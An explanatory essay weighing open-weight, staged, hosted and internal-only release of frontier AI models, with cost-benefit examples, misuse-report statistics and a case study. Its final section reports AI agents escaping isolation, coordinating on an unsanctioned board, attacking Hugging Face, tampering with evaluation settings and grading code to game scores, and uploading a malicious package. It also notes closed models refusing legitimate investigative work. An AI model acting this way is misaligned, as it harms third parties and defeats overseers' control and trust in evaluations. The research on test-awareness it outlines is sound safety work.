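# Open, staged or closed: counting the costs and benefits of releasing frontier AI models

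## What a release decision is and how its costs and benefits are counted

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, whose abilities match or come close to the best of its day. The release decision is the developer's choice of who may use the model, when, and on what terms. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, many sell access to it through their own servers, and some models are never made available outside the company that trained them.

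Much of the argument concerns a model's weights, also called its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights, a fairly short program and enough computing power can run the model. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the 2.8 trillion weights of a model named Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, to change how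 it behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests.

### What the developer can still do afterwards

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the choices along a gradient, from systems that only the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The table reduces that gradient to five positions.

| Who has the model | Monitor use | Refuse users or requests | Patch faults | Withdraw the model |
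|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only: the developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access: chosen outsiders | Yes on the developer's servers; barely once outsiders hold a copy | Yes at the door; afterwards only on its own servers | Yes on its own servers; otherwise recipients must install the fix | Yes on its own servers; otherwise only by contract |
| Hosted access: customers of an app or programming interface | Yes | Yes, though some users get round the filters | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
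| Open weights: anyone | No | No; users can train the refusals away | Only for users who choose to update | No |
| Fully open: anyone, with training data and code | No | No | Only for users who choose to update | No |

The top row is less safe than it looks, because a developer can do harm with a model it has not released. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises OpenAI's investigation, which identified the main driver as IM1, a research model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone outside the company.

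Vetted access can mean letting outsiders query the model on the developer's servers or giving them the weights. The developer can end server access by closing accounts, but outsiders who have the weights can pass them on, and the developer may never learn of it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

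*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer that provides hosted access can identify users, limit how much they ask for and block them at any time. Customers have less privacy and stability under this arrangement, since the provider may see what they type and can change the model without notice.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses those controls. Hugging Face or GitHub can take down a copy, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can find the file elsewhere. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the governance group Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat the fact that a release can't be reversed as a defining feature of the problem. A developer that waits can still release the model later, and economists call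 the value of keeping that choice option value. Publishing the training data and code along with the weights doesn't further reduce the developer's control over the model. It lets outsiders check what went into the model and try to rebuild it, which they can't do with the weights alone. Most models that people call "open source" are open-weight only.

Staged release is better thought of as a progression through the rows of this table over time, although Solaiman lists it as a separate level. The developer can stop or turn back at any row above open weights.

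### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Before 2019, researchers routinely shared trained models. On 14 February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. The company released a version less than a tenth the size and described its decision as an experiment. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but argued that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and allow more time for discussion. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote the next day that academic language researchers had mostly reacted badly. Six months later, MIT Technology Review's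 *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described a field split over whether the decision was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt.

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after announcing it. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this arrangement in detail. Some of the findings were worrying. In one group of readers at Cornell, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. But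 when OpenAI monitored public forums, it found discussion of misuse and hardly any sign of people attempting it.

Meanwhile, GPT-2 was becoming less of a secret as others replicated it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student in Munich built a copy but decided not to publish it. A group at Brown University did publish its copy, partly to show that replication was possible.

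It is unclear from the record whether the nine-month delay did any good. An absence of visible misuse is what one would expect if the delay gave people time to prepare, but it is equally what one would expect if the model was never very dangerous. The assessment of a release also depends heavily on which earlier version is used for comparison. One of OpenAI's reasons for publishing the full model was that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. Measured from the 355-million version, which scored 6.07, the increase is more than four times as large. The 774-million version was available for comparison only because OpenAI had itself published it that August.

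Few later developers have waited so long. Commey compares GPT-2 with four more recent releases, which were chosen to show different routes and so don't indicate what is typical. Meta with Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1, and OpenAI with gpt-oss all published weights on the day of the announcement. The delay is counted from the announcement, so it leaves out earlier testing. OpenAI, for example, had already fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become.

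Moonshot took a middle course with Kimi K3, opening hosted access on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights eleven days later. It had fixed the second date in advance, with a countdown on Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026). OpenAI's delay in 2019 differed in kind as well as length, because the company said that August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan for the last step. Time between stages is most useful to a developer that is prepared to act on what it learns.

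Not everyone who can download a published model can run it. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for such models. Solaiman and colleagues say the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A small hospital probably couldn't run either model on its own hardware, though it could rent the machines or use a smaller derivative.

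### Compared with what?

Cost-benefit analysis lists what people gain and lose from a choice, expresses these gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and compares the total with the total for an alternative, or counterfactual. The net benefit of a release is undefined unless the analysis specifies that alternative. Since nobody knows in advance what a release will lead to, the analysis counts each consequence at its expected value, which is its size multiplied by its probability.

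Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. The numbers here are invented and cover society as a whole over one year, in millions of dollars. With open weights, users gain 100. There is also a 2% chance that someone uses the model for an attack costing 3,000, an expected harm of 60. The expected net benefit of the release is 100 − 60 = 40. Whether the release is a good idea depends on what would happen otherwise.

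| Alternative to publishing | Users' gain | Expected harm | Net value | Advantage of publishing (40 less net value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | 0 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Host it (chance of attack 0.5%) | 80 | 15 | 65 | −25 |
| Host it, when a rival has already published equivalent weights (chance of attack 2%) | 98 | 60 | 38 | +2 |

The release is the same in every row. An advocate of openness who compares it with withholding the model finds a gain of 40, while an advocate of hosting who compares it with hosting finds a loss of 25. Both have done the sum correctly, but either would be wrong to use an alternative that the developer was never going to choose.

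The last row is what people mean when they say a capability is "out there anyway". The attacker can already use the rival's weights, so publishing adds no expected harm. Its marginal risk, the risk added to what people could already do, is zero. But users who wanted weights can also download the rival's model, so publishing adds very little benefit. Someone who applied the argument only to attackers would leave the hosted gain at 80 and count the release's benefit as 20 instead of 2.

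It is also hard to judge a release's expected value from its outcome. In this example, 98 releases out of 100 lead to no attack, and an observer of any of those would record a gain of 100 and no harm. If the true chance of an attack were 4%, the expected harm would be 120 and the release would have an expected value of −20, yet 96 times out of 100 it would look the same. GPT-2's quiet nine months are therefore weak evidence that its release was worth the risk.

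In late 2026, the middle row comes closest to describing a developer at the frontier. The strongest models on offer are hosted, and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier. Developers may hold better models in private. On these figures, the middle row applies to a frontier developer that hosts its model today for some months, and the last row applies once someone publishes an equivalent model.

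### Time, and whose account it is

Gains and losses that arrive at different dates need a common measure. Discounting supplies one by giving less weight to whatever comes later. Commey's model, which compares release policies from the standpoint of society, puts the pieces together in a single line:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit per year at time t after the decision, and H(t) is the expected harm per year. The factor e^(−ρt) discounts later years at the annual rate ρ, and the integral adds up all future years. The last term, I, is the expected losses, counted once, that arise because nobody can recall the copies.

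Commey sets ρ at 0.35 in his illustrative baseline. A benefit of 100 counts as about 70 if it comes in a year and as 3 if it comes in ten years. A benefit of 1 a year for ever adds up to 1/0.35, or roughly 2.9, so a one-time charge of 2.9 cancels it. This rate is steep compared with the few per cent that governments use for roads and dams. It can be defended for benefits because models go out of date fast. It is harder to defend for harms, since an attack in ten years will hurt its victims as much as one today, and at this rate the result depends almost entirely on the size of the figure the analyst chooses for I.

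The sum also depends on whose gains and losses it includes. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the victims of an attack or the customers of a firm that used the model to repair its software. A calculation for society as a whole includes externalities. Commey's formula for the developer starts with the company's profit and subtracts only the share of the harm that the company will have to bear, for example through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. Bengio and colleagues judge that developers currently bear only part of the potential cost.

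In the middle row, society does better by 25 if the developer hosts the model than if it publishes the weights. If the developer bears a tenth of any harm and earns 30 by hosting or 5 by publishing, it nets 28.5 from hosting and −1 from publishing, so it hosts. Another company might earn 40 by publishing, because free weights undercut a competitor's main product. That company would net 34 from publishing and the same 28.5 from hosting, so it would publish at society's expense.

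Conversely, a company that relies on subscription revenue may keep a model hosted when society would gain from open weights, because its accounts leave out the protection that outside defenders would have built with them. Commey concludes that a developer's ranking of the options is a poor guide to how they rank for society.

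## The case for open release

If the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, a few companies decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Elizabeth Seger, who advises on AI governance at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an MIT Technology Review article). Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Published weights nearly meet this definition, though the chips needed to run them don't.

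### Power over the technology

Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate their work with tools they can only rent. People who rent a model can lose access to it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for a time. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, cites this case and argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that access to closed models can become a bargaining chip in a trade dispute, with their users caught in the middle. An organisation that ran downloaded weights on its own machines could have kept working during the shutdown.

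The argument applies even to well-run companies. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) grants that many leaders of frontier labs are thoughtful, but he objects that a company that controls access starts to see itself as the governor of the technology, a role nobody gave it.

Releasing weights spreads control over how a model is used, but not the ability to train the next one. Brooks admits that frontier models need immense capital and that the few firms able to pay may publish their work only for a while. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of weights, had already suggested that it might keep future models closed. Landay says the result is the "same concentration of power, different flag" if "open" only means "downloadable".

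An essay from the think tank Chatham House makes a stronger claim, that only measures to decentralise access to AI can mitigate the concentration of power. This seems too strong, because competition law and publicly owned AI services could also limit what a dominant company can do. But a law can be repealed and a public service can close, whereas nobody can take back a downloaded model. The irreversibility that worries critics of open release therefore also makes it a reliable protection against being cut off.

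### Who is making the argument

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, publicly supported open release on 24 July 2026, when the US government was considering a ban on Chinese open models. He shared an open letter, also available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights expand access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. It adds that a handful of closed models would each be a single point of failure.

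Huang's company, Nvidia, stands to gain from this. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that more freely available models mean more customers for the chips that run them, and that Nvidia's biggest closed-model customers are trying to depend on it less. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the fully open Olmo models, lists this motive first among the reasons people support openness. Companies like to "commoditise their complements", that is, to make whatever people buy alongside their own product as cheap as possible. The letter's signatories include other chip makers, firms that rent out computing power, and firms that build products on other companies' models.

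Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their strongest models closed. The letter opposes a ban, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to publish anything. Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, didn't sign, so stated opinion matches commercial interest on both sides.

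In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, an essay for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, Frank argues that most of AI's value will come from applications and that most applications will use open models. He treats open models as infrastructure, like roads, that start-ups need to build anything else, and expects these models to save money too. He also claims that nearly the whole industry apart from Anthropic doesn't believe in the risks people associate with language models. But the companies that signed the letter, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, agreed that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

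### What researchers can do with the weights

A customer of a hosted model sends it text and gets text back. Some services also show the model's probabilities for each word or allow limited fine-tuning. But only the company's staff can examine the model's inner workings, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes.

This matters for safety research because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, and an outside researcher who has the weights could investigate whether it does.

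1. Save a copy of the weights, so that every experiment uses the same model. A hosted model can change between two experiments, and the filters around it can hide how the model itself would have answered.
2. Give the model some prompts that look like tests and others that look like ordinary work. While it runs, record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes on the way to an answer.
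3. Search the activations for a pattern that is present for the test-like prompts and absent for the others.
4. Run the test-like prompts again while removing that pattern from the activations. If the model now behaves worse, recognising the test was probably part of the reason it had behaved well.
5. Fine-tune copies of the model to find out how little extra training brings the bad behaviour back, then publish the altered copies so that others can check the result.

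With hosted access, the researcher could compare the model's answers to the two sets of prompts but would have to guess the cause of any difference. Solaiman and colleagues note that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often requires the weights.

A developer could give the weights to a few trusted researchers without publishing them. This option reduces the benefit of a full release, although, according to Solaiman and colleagues, a developer that picks researchers by their area of expertise may miss contributions it didn't foresee. Other open models also reduce the benefit, since a researcher who can already run these experiments on one strong model gains less from a second. The benefit is largest when the new model behaves in ways that older open models don't.

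Supporters often compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for repairing them. A programmer can usually fix a mistake in Linux by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's weights contain no such lines, so a repair often means more training. Bengio and colleagues say that open release makes people more likely to discover harmful flaws but doesn't guarantee that they will. They also warn that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

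### What the weights leave out

Landay objects that publishing weights is only "open distribution", because outsiders still can't see how the developer built the model or what data it was trained on. For instance, they can measure whether a model treats two groups of people differently, but they can't trace the difference to the training data.

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes a study in which researchers added new information to the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise and forget it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, because the finished weights would have shown them only what the model still knew at the end.

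Frank replies, first, that the training data is essentially everything on the internet that a developer can collect, plus the output of other models, and second, that most users can customise, deploy and audit a model without being able to rebuild it. The second reply is convincing for a company that wants a cheap and adaptable tool. It is less convincing for auditors, who can test what a model does but may be unable to find out why. The first reply doesn't help them, because developers filter and mix their data in different ways, and auditors would want to examine those choices.

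Most of the strongest open models fall short of this standard. Lambert classes Moonshot's Kimi, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weights only, and Olmo as one of the few models released with their data and code. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot published its data collection method for Kimi K3 but not the datasets. Researchers who want to study how training shapes a model have to use Olmo or something like it, because models near the frontier come without their data.

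### Private data and neglected languages

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send anyone their data. A hosting provider can promise to keep medical notes or legal papers confidential, but Brooks calls such promises "parchment guarantees" and prefers the technical assurance that the data never leaves the building. Local users also decide when to change versions and which uses to allow. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, for example, the company's investigators switched to an open model because closed ones had refused much of the work.

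Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that its developer ignored. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. A Tony Blair Institute report records that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model because it took sovereignty to mean owning the layer of adaptation. Owning that layer doesn't always bring complete independence, though. Lambert notes that the terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, a condition that Gemma 4's licence dropped.

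Brooks counted more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Qwen by August 2025. These figures show that many people experiment with open models, but not how many of those derivatives anybody uses, or how many serve people whom a hosted model would have served badly.

### From downloading a model to using it

A model that anyone can download may still be useless to most people. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three dimensions.

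**Resourcing** covers the chips, storage, electricity and money needed to run or adapt a model. **Technical usability** covers whether people can operate it, which depends on their skills, the available software, the licence and whether someone has built a simple interface. **Utility** covers what they get out of it once it works, including the languages it handles, the length of text it accepts and the quality of its documentation.

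A model can do well on one dimension and badly on another. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had open weights, but Swahili wasn't among its eight officially supported languages. GPT-4 was closed but supported Swahili. A Swahili speaker with no technical training was better off with the closed model, while a laboratory in Nairobi with enough chips might have preferred to fine-tune Llama.

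Kimi K3 shows how much hardware running a model can now require. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, because the model runs better across a large group of chips with fast connections between them, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains, but the minimum is lower. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and says that the older B200 requires at least sixteen. Loading the weights alone would take 20 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each and would together cost about $500,000 at Solaiman and colleagues' prices.

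One answer supporters give is that users can rent the hardware. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on machines that cost $64 an hour at its "spot" rate, the price for spare capacity that a provider can usually take back at short notice. At that rate, a university group could run a ten-hour experiment for $640, but keeping the model available all year would cost about $561,000.

Users of an open model can also let a third party host it. NVIDIA, for instance, offers Kimi K3 as a trial service. Users can then switch hosts without switching models, which they can't do when the developer is the only host. However, according to Lambert, Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold to make a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot, so Moonshot keeps some power over larger hosts.

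People can also use a smaller model distilled from the original, meaning one trained to imitate it. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, and Solaiman and colleagues say that a version with eight billion parameters can run on a personal computer, though small models generally lose some of the original's ability.

Each of these routes gives up something that made open weights attractive.

| How people use the model | Data stays with the user | User can study and change the weights | Full ability |
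|---|---|---|---|
| On their own large machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On rented machines | Only if the cloud company is trustworthy | Yes | Yes |
| Through a third-party host | No | Usually not | Yes |
| As a small derivative on a personal computer | Yes | Yes, but only the derivative's | No |

Only the option in the first row keeps every benefit, and few organisations can afford it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concludes that open models need public infrastructure, meaning institutions that supply the computing power, adaptation and oversight that most people can't provide. On that view, publishing the weights is necessary but achieves much less if nobody pays for that infrastructure.

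### Who would otherwise go without

The case for open release depends on giving access to people who would otherwise lack it. Most people who want a chatbot can already use one, because developers and hosting platforms offer free, limited use of most popular models. The gains go to people whom hosted access can't serve: researchers who need to see activations, organisations whose data can't leave their premises, speakers of languages that no provider supports well, and residents of countries that a provider blocks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI. Open weights could help raise that share, but only where someone also supplies the chips and skills.

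The case for open release also depends on people doing more good than harm with the access. Making a model cheaper and easier to run helps criminals as well as rural clinics, and Solaiman and colleagues note that high running costs can discourage malicious users. In his letter, Huang expects defenders to benefit from wide access. According to Forlini, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

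Some supporters have begun to question their confidence about cyber risk. After a run of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", but expected the surge in newly found vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

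## The case for closed release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that powerful models can do great harm, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer puts in place and how it tests them. A developer that hosts its model controls those safeguards for as long as the model is on sale, whereas one that publishes the weights leaves the choice of safeguards to whoever downloads them.

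### What a host can do

Requests to a hosted model and its answers all pass through servers the developer controls. The developer can check both with a classifier, usually a smaller model that estimates the likelihood that text is part of an attempt to make a pathogen, for example. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the service refuses.

Setting the threshold is hard because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The service stops 950 dangerous requests and misses 50, but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged requests is dangerous. If the developer lowers the threshold to catch some of the remaining 50, the service turns away more biologists and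 security engineers with legitimate questions.

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when a person asks for a hacking tool one innocent-looking piece at a time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company handles such cases. Staff pick up suspicious activity from detection tools, partners and public sources, then review what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, identify them. They ban the accounts and use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards.

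If someone finds wording that gets past a closed model's classifier, the developer can change the classifier, and the fix applies to every later request. The developer of a published model can only offer a new version, which attackers have no reason to install.

A host can also withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did in June 2026 under the Commerce Department's order. No order could have taken Kimi K3 out of use once Moonshot had published the weights.

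### What the misuse reports show

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The grounds for a ban include breaking the company's commercial terms or using Claude from a country where it isn't offered, so the total isn't a count of dangerous people.

A smaller study by Anthropic is more informative. The company examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing cases with enough detail. It compared the attackers' actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and found that they were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Nobody could have done this study on a downloaded model, because people who run their own copy leave no record with the developer.

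Anthropic's most recent report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit copying, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Advocates of closed release could cite this as a sign that the strongest models are well protected, though those models were available for only part of the period and the report would not include any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

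Counts of bans have the same weakness. If a company bans 900 attackers, it may have caught nine-tenths of 1,000 or one-tenth of 9,000. To find out which, it could hire a known number of people to misuse the service and see how many it catches. The counts also don't show how many of the people Anthropic banned opened new accounts or went to another provider or an open model, as some presumably did. The reports are good evidence that hosting lets a developer find and interrupt misuse, but they don't measure how much misuse hosting prevents.

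### Controls that tighten with capability

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that controls should become stricter as models become more capable. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei wanted the US government to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with more aggressive rules if AI systems became more of a threat. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted companies to improve their models slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His latest proposal, quoted in Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), is to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

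OpenAI described its own version in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A spokesperson said the new requirements could slow releases, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

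Part of the reasoning behind the rule is that as models become more dangerous, controls must stop a larger share of the harm to keep the remaining harm constant. In the invented example from the first section, an attack had an expected harm of 60 with open weights and 15 with hosting, so hosting removed three-quarters of the harm. Suppose the next model makes the attack four times as likely. Its expected harm without controls is 240, and the old controls would leave 60, the same as releasing the earlier model with open weights. To get back to 15, the developer needs controls that stop about 94% of the harm instead of 75%.

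This assumes that the developer should hold expected harm steady. A cost-benefit analysis might accept more harm from a model that brought users much larger gains. The rule is easier to defend when nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, or when nobody trusts the estimates of benefit and harm.

It also depends on someone being able to judge whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he expects disputes over these judgments, given the state of the science of risk assessment. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could at least measure. Amodei is open to a cap but prefers thresholds because they give companies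 a reason to build safer technology.

Both companies sell hosted access, and the rule suits their business. A host whose model crosses a threshold can add classifiers and keep selling access. A developer that publishes weights can't comply in the same way, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading the model. The two companies therefore have a motive to overstate the danger, just as Nvidia has a motive to understate it, but neither motive shows how dangerous the models are.

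### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei gave no date for ending the pause. He added that the company had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

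Some news stories confused this pause on general release, which keeps existing models from most customers, with another decision in the same essay. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. As Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights against theft and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values.

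Amodei calls the delays costly, but investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The shares may have risen for other reasons, and the company presumably lost some sales. Still, the pause is a weak test of whether Anthropic would hold a model back if shareholders objected.

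### How control leaks away

Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The attackers behind the 832 cyber accounts got some use out of Claude before Anthropic blocked them. But imperfect safeguards can prevent a lot of harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", concedes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

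A bigger difficulty is that outsiders can distil a hosted model from its answers alone. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or around 850 per account.

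Classifiers that look for dangerous requests do little to help here, because each question can be harmless. The host has to recognise the pattern across accounts, and in this case the exchanges went on for months. The figures show how much material a determined imitator can collect, but not how good a model Alibaba could have trained on the answers.

Theft would be worse for the host, since the thief would have the actual model and could run it without the classifiers on the developer's servers. Nolan reports that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal. Commey adds that banned users may buy access through intermediaries. A defender of closed release can reply that few people could run thousands of fraudulent accounts or break into a well-guarded company, so hosting still keeps out opportunistic adversaries. That reply is much weaker if a thief or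 imitator publishes the stolen or copied model, because everyone can then use it.

Customers also depend on the host's decisions about what they may do. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic let itself use its top model for frontier AI research and had said it would sabotage others who tried. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can switch to another, but not if all the leading hosts refuse the same work, as Hugging Face's investigators found after the July intrusion.

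### Keeping the model inside the company

Some people at the leading companies want to go further and keep the best models internal. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and that staff have discussed reserving future ones for internal use. Some think the companies should stop training new models.

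Keeping a model internal avoids several problems that come with hosting it for the public. Its users are employees the company can identify, rather than millions of strangers. Outsiders can't keep rewording a prompt until it gets past the classifier, and they can't train a rival model on its answers because they never see them.

The public can still benefit from such a model. If it proved an open mathematical conjecture, for example, other mathematicians could build on the proof without using the model. Mills mentions a similar proposal, in which companies would keep frontier models to themselves but offer products based on them for business, science and mathematics.

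An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company's staff may misuse the model, or it may act in ways nobody intended. Either can harm people outside the company, who can't examine the model or know what it can do. Outside researchers can at least test how a hosted model behaves.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face shows what can go wrong. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. The main driver of the attack was IM1, the unreleased research model. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also found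 that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei has since argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults would be much more dangerous. Johnson writes that models from companies besides OpenAI, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, also escaped their internal testing environments during the summer. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library for Python.

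The intrusion is a clear example of an externality because the experiment harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. California has sued OpenAI over the intrusion.

The attack is weak evidence that OpenAI should have released the model. The agents escaped during testing, and a careful developer tests a model before any release. Promising to publish the model later therefore wouldn't have prevented the attack, though better isolation might have. OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

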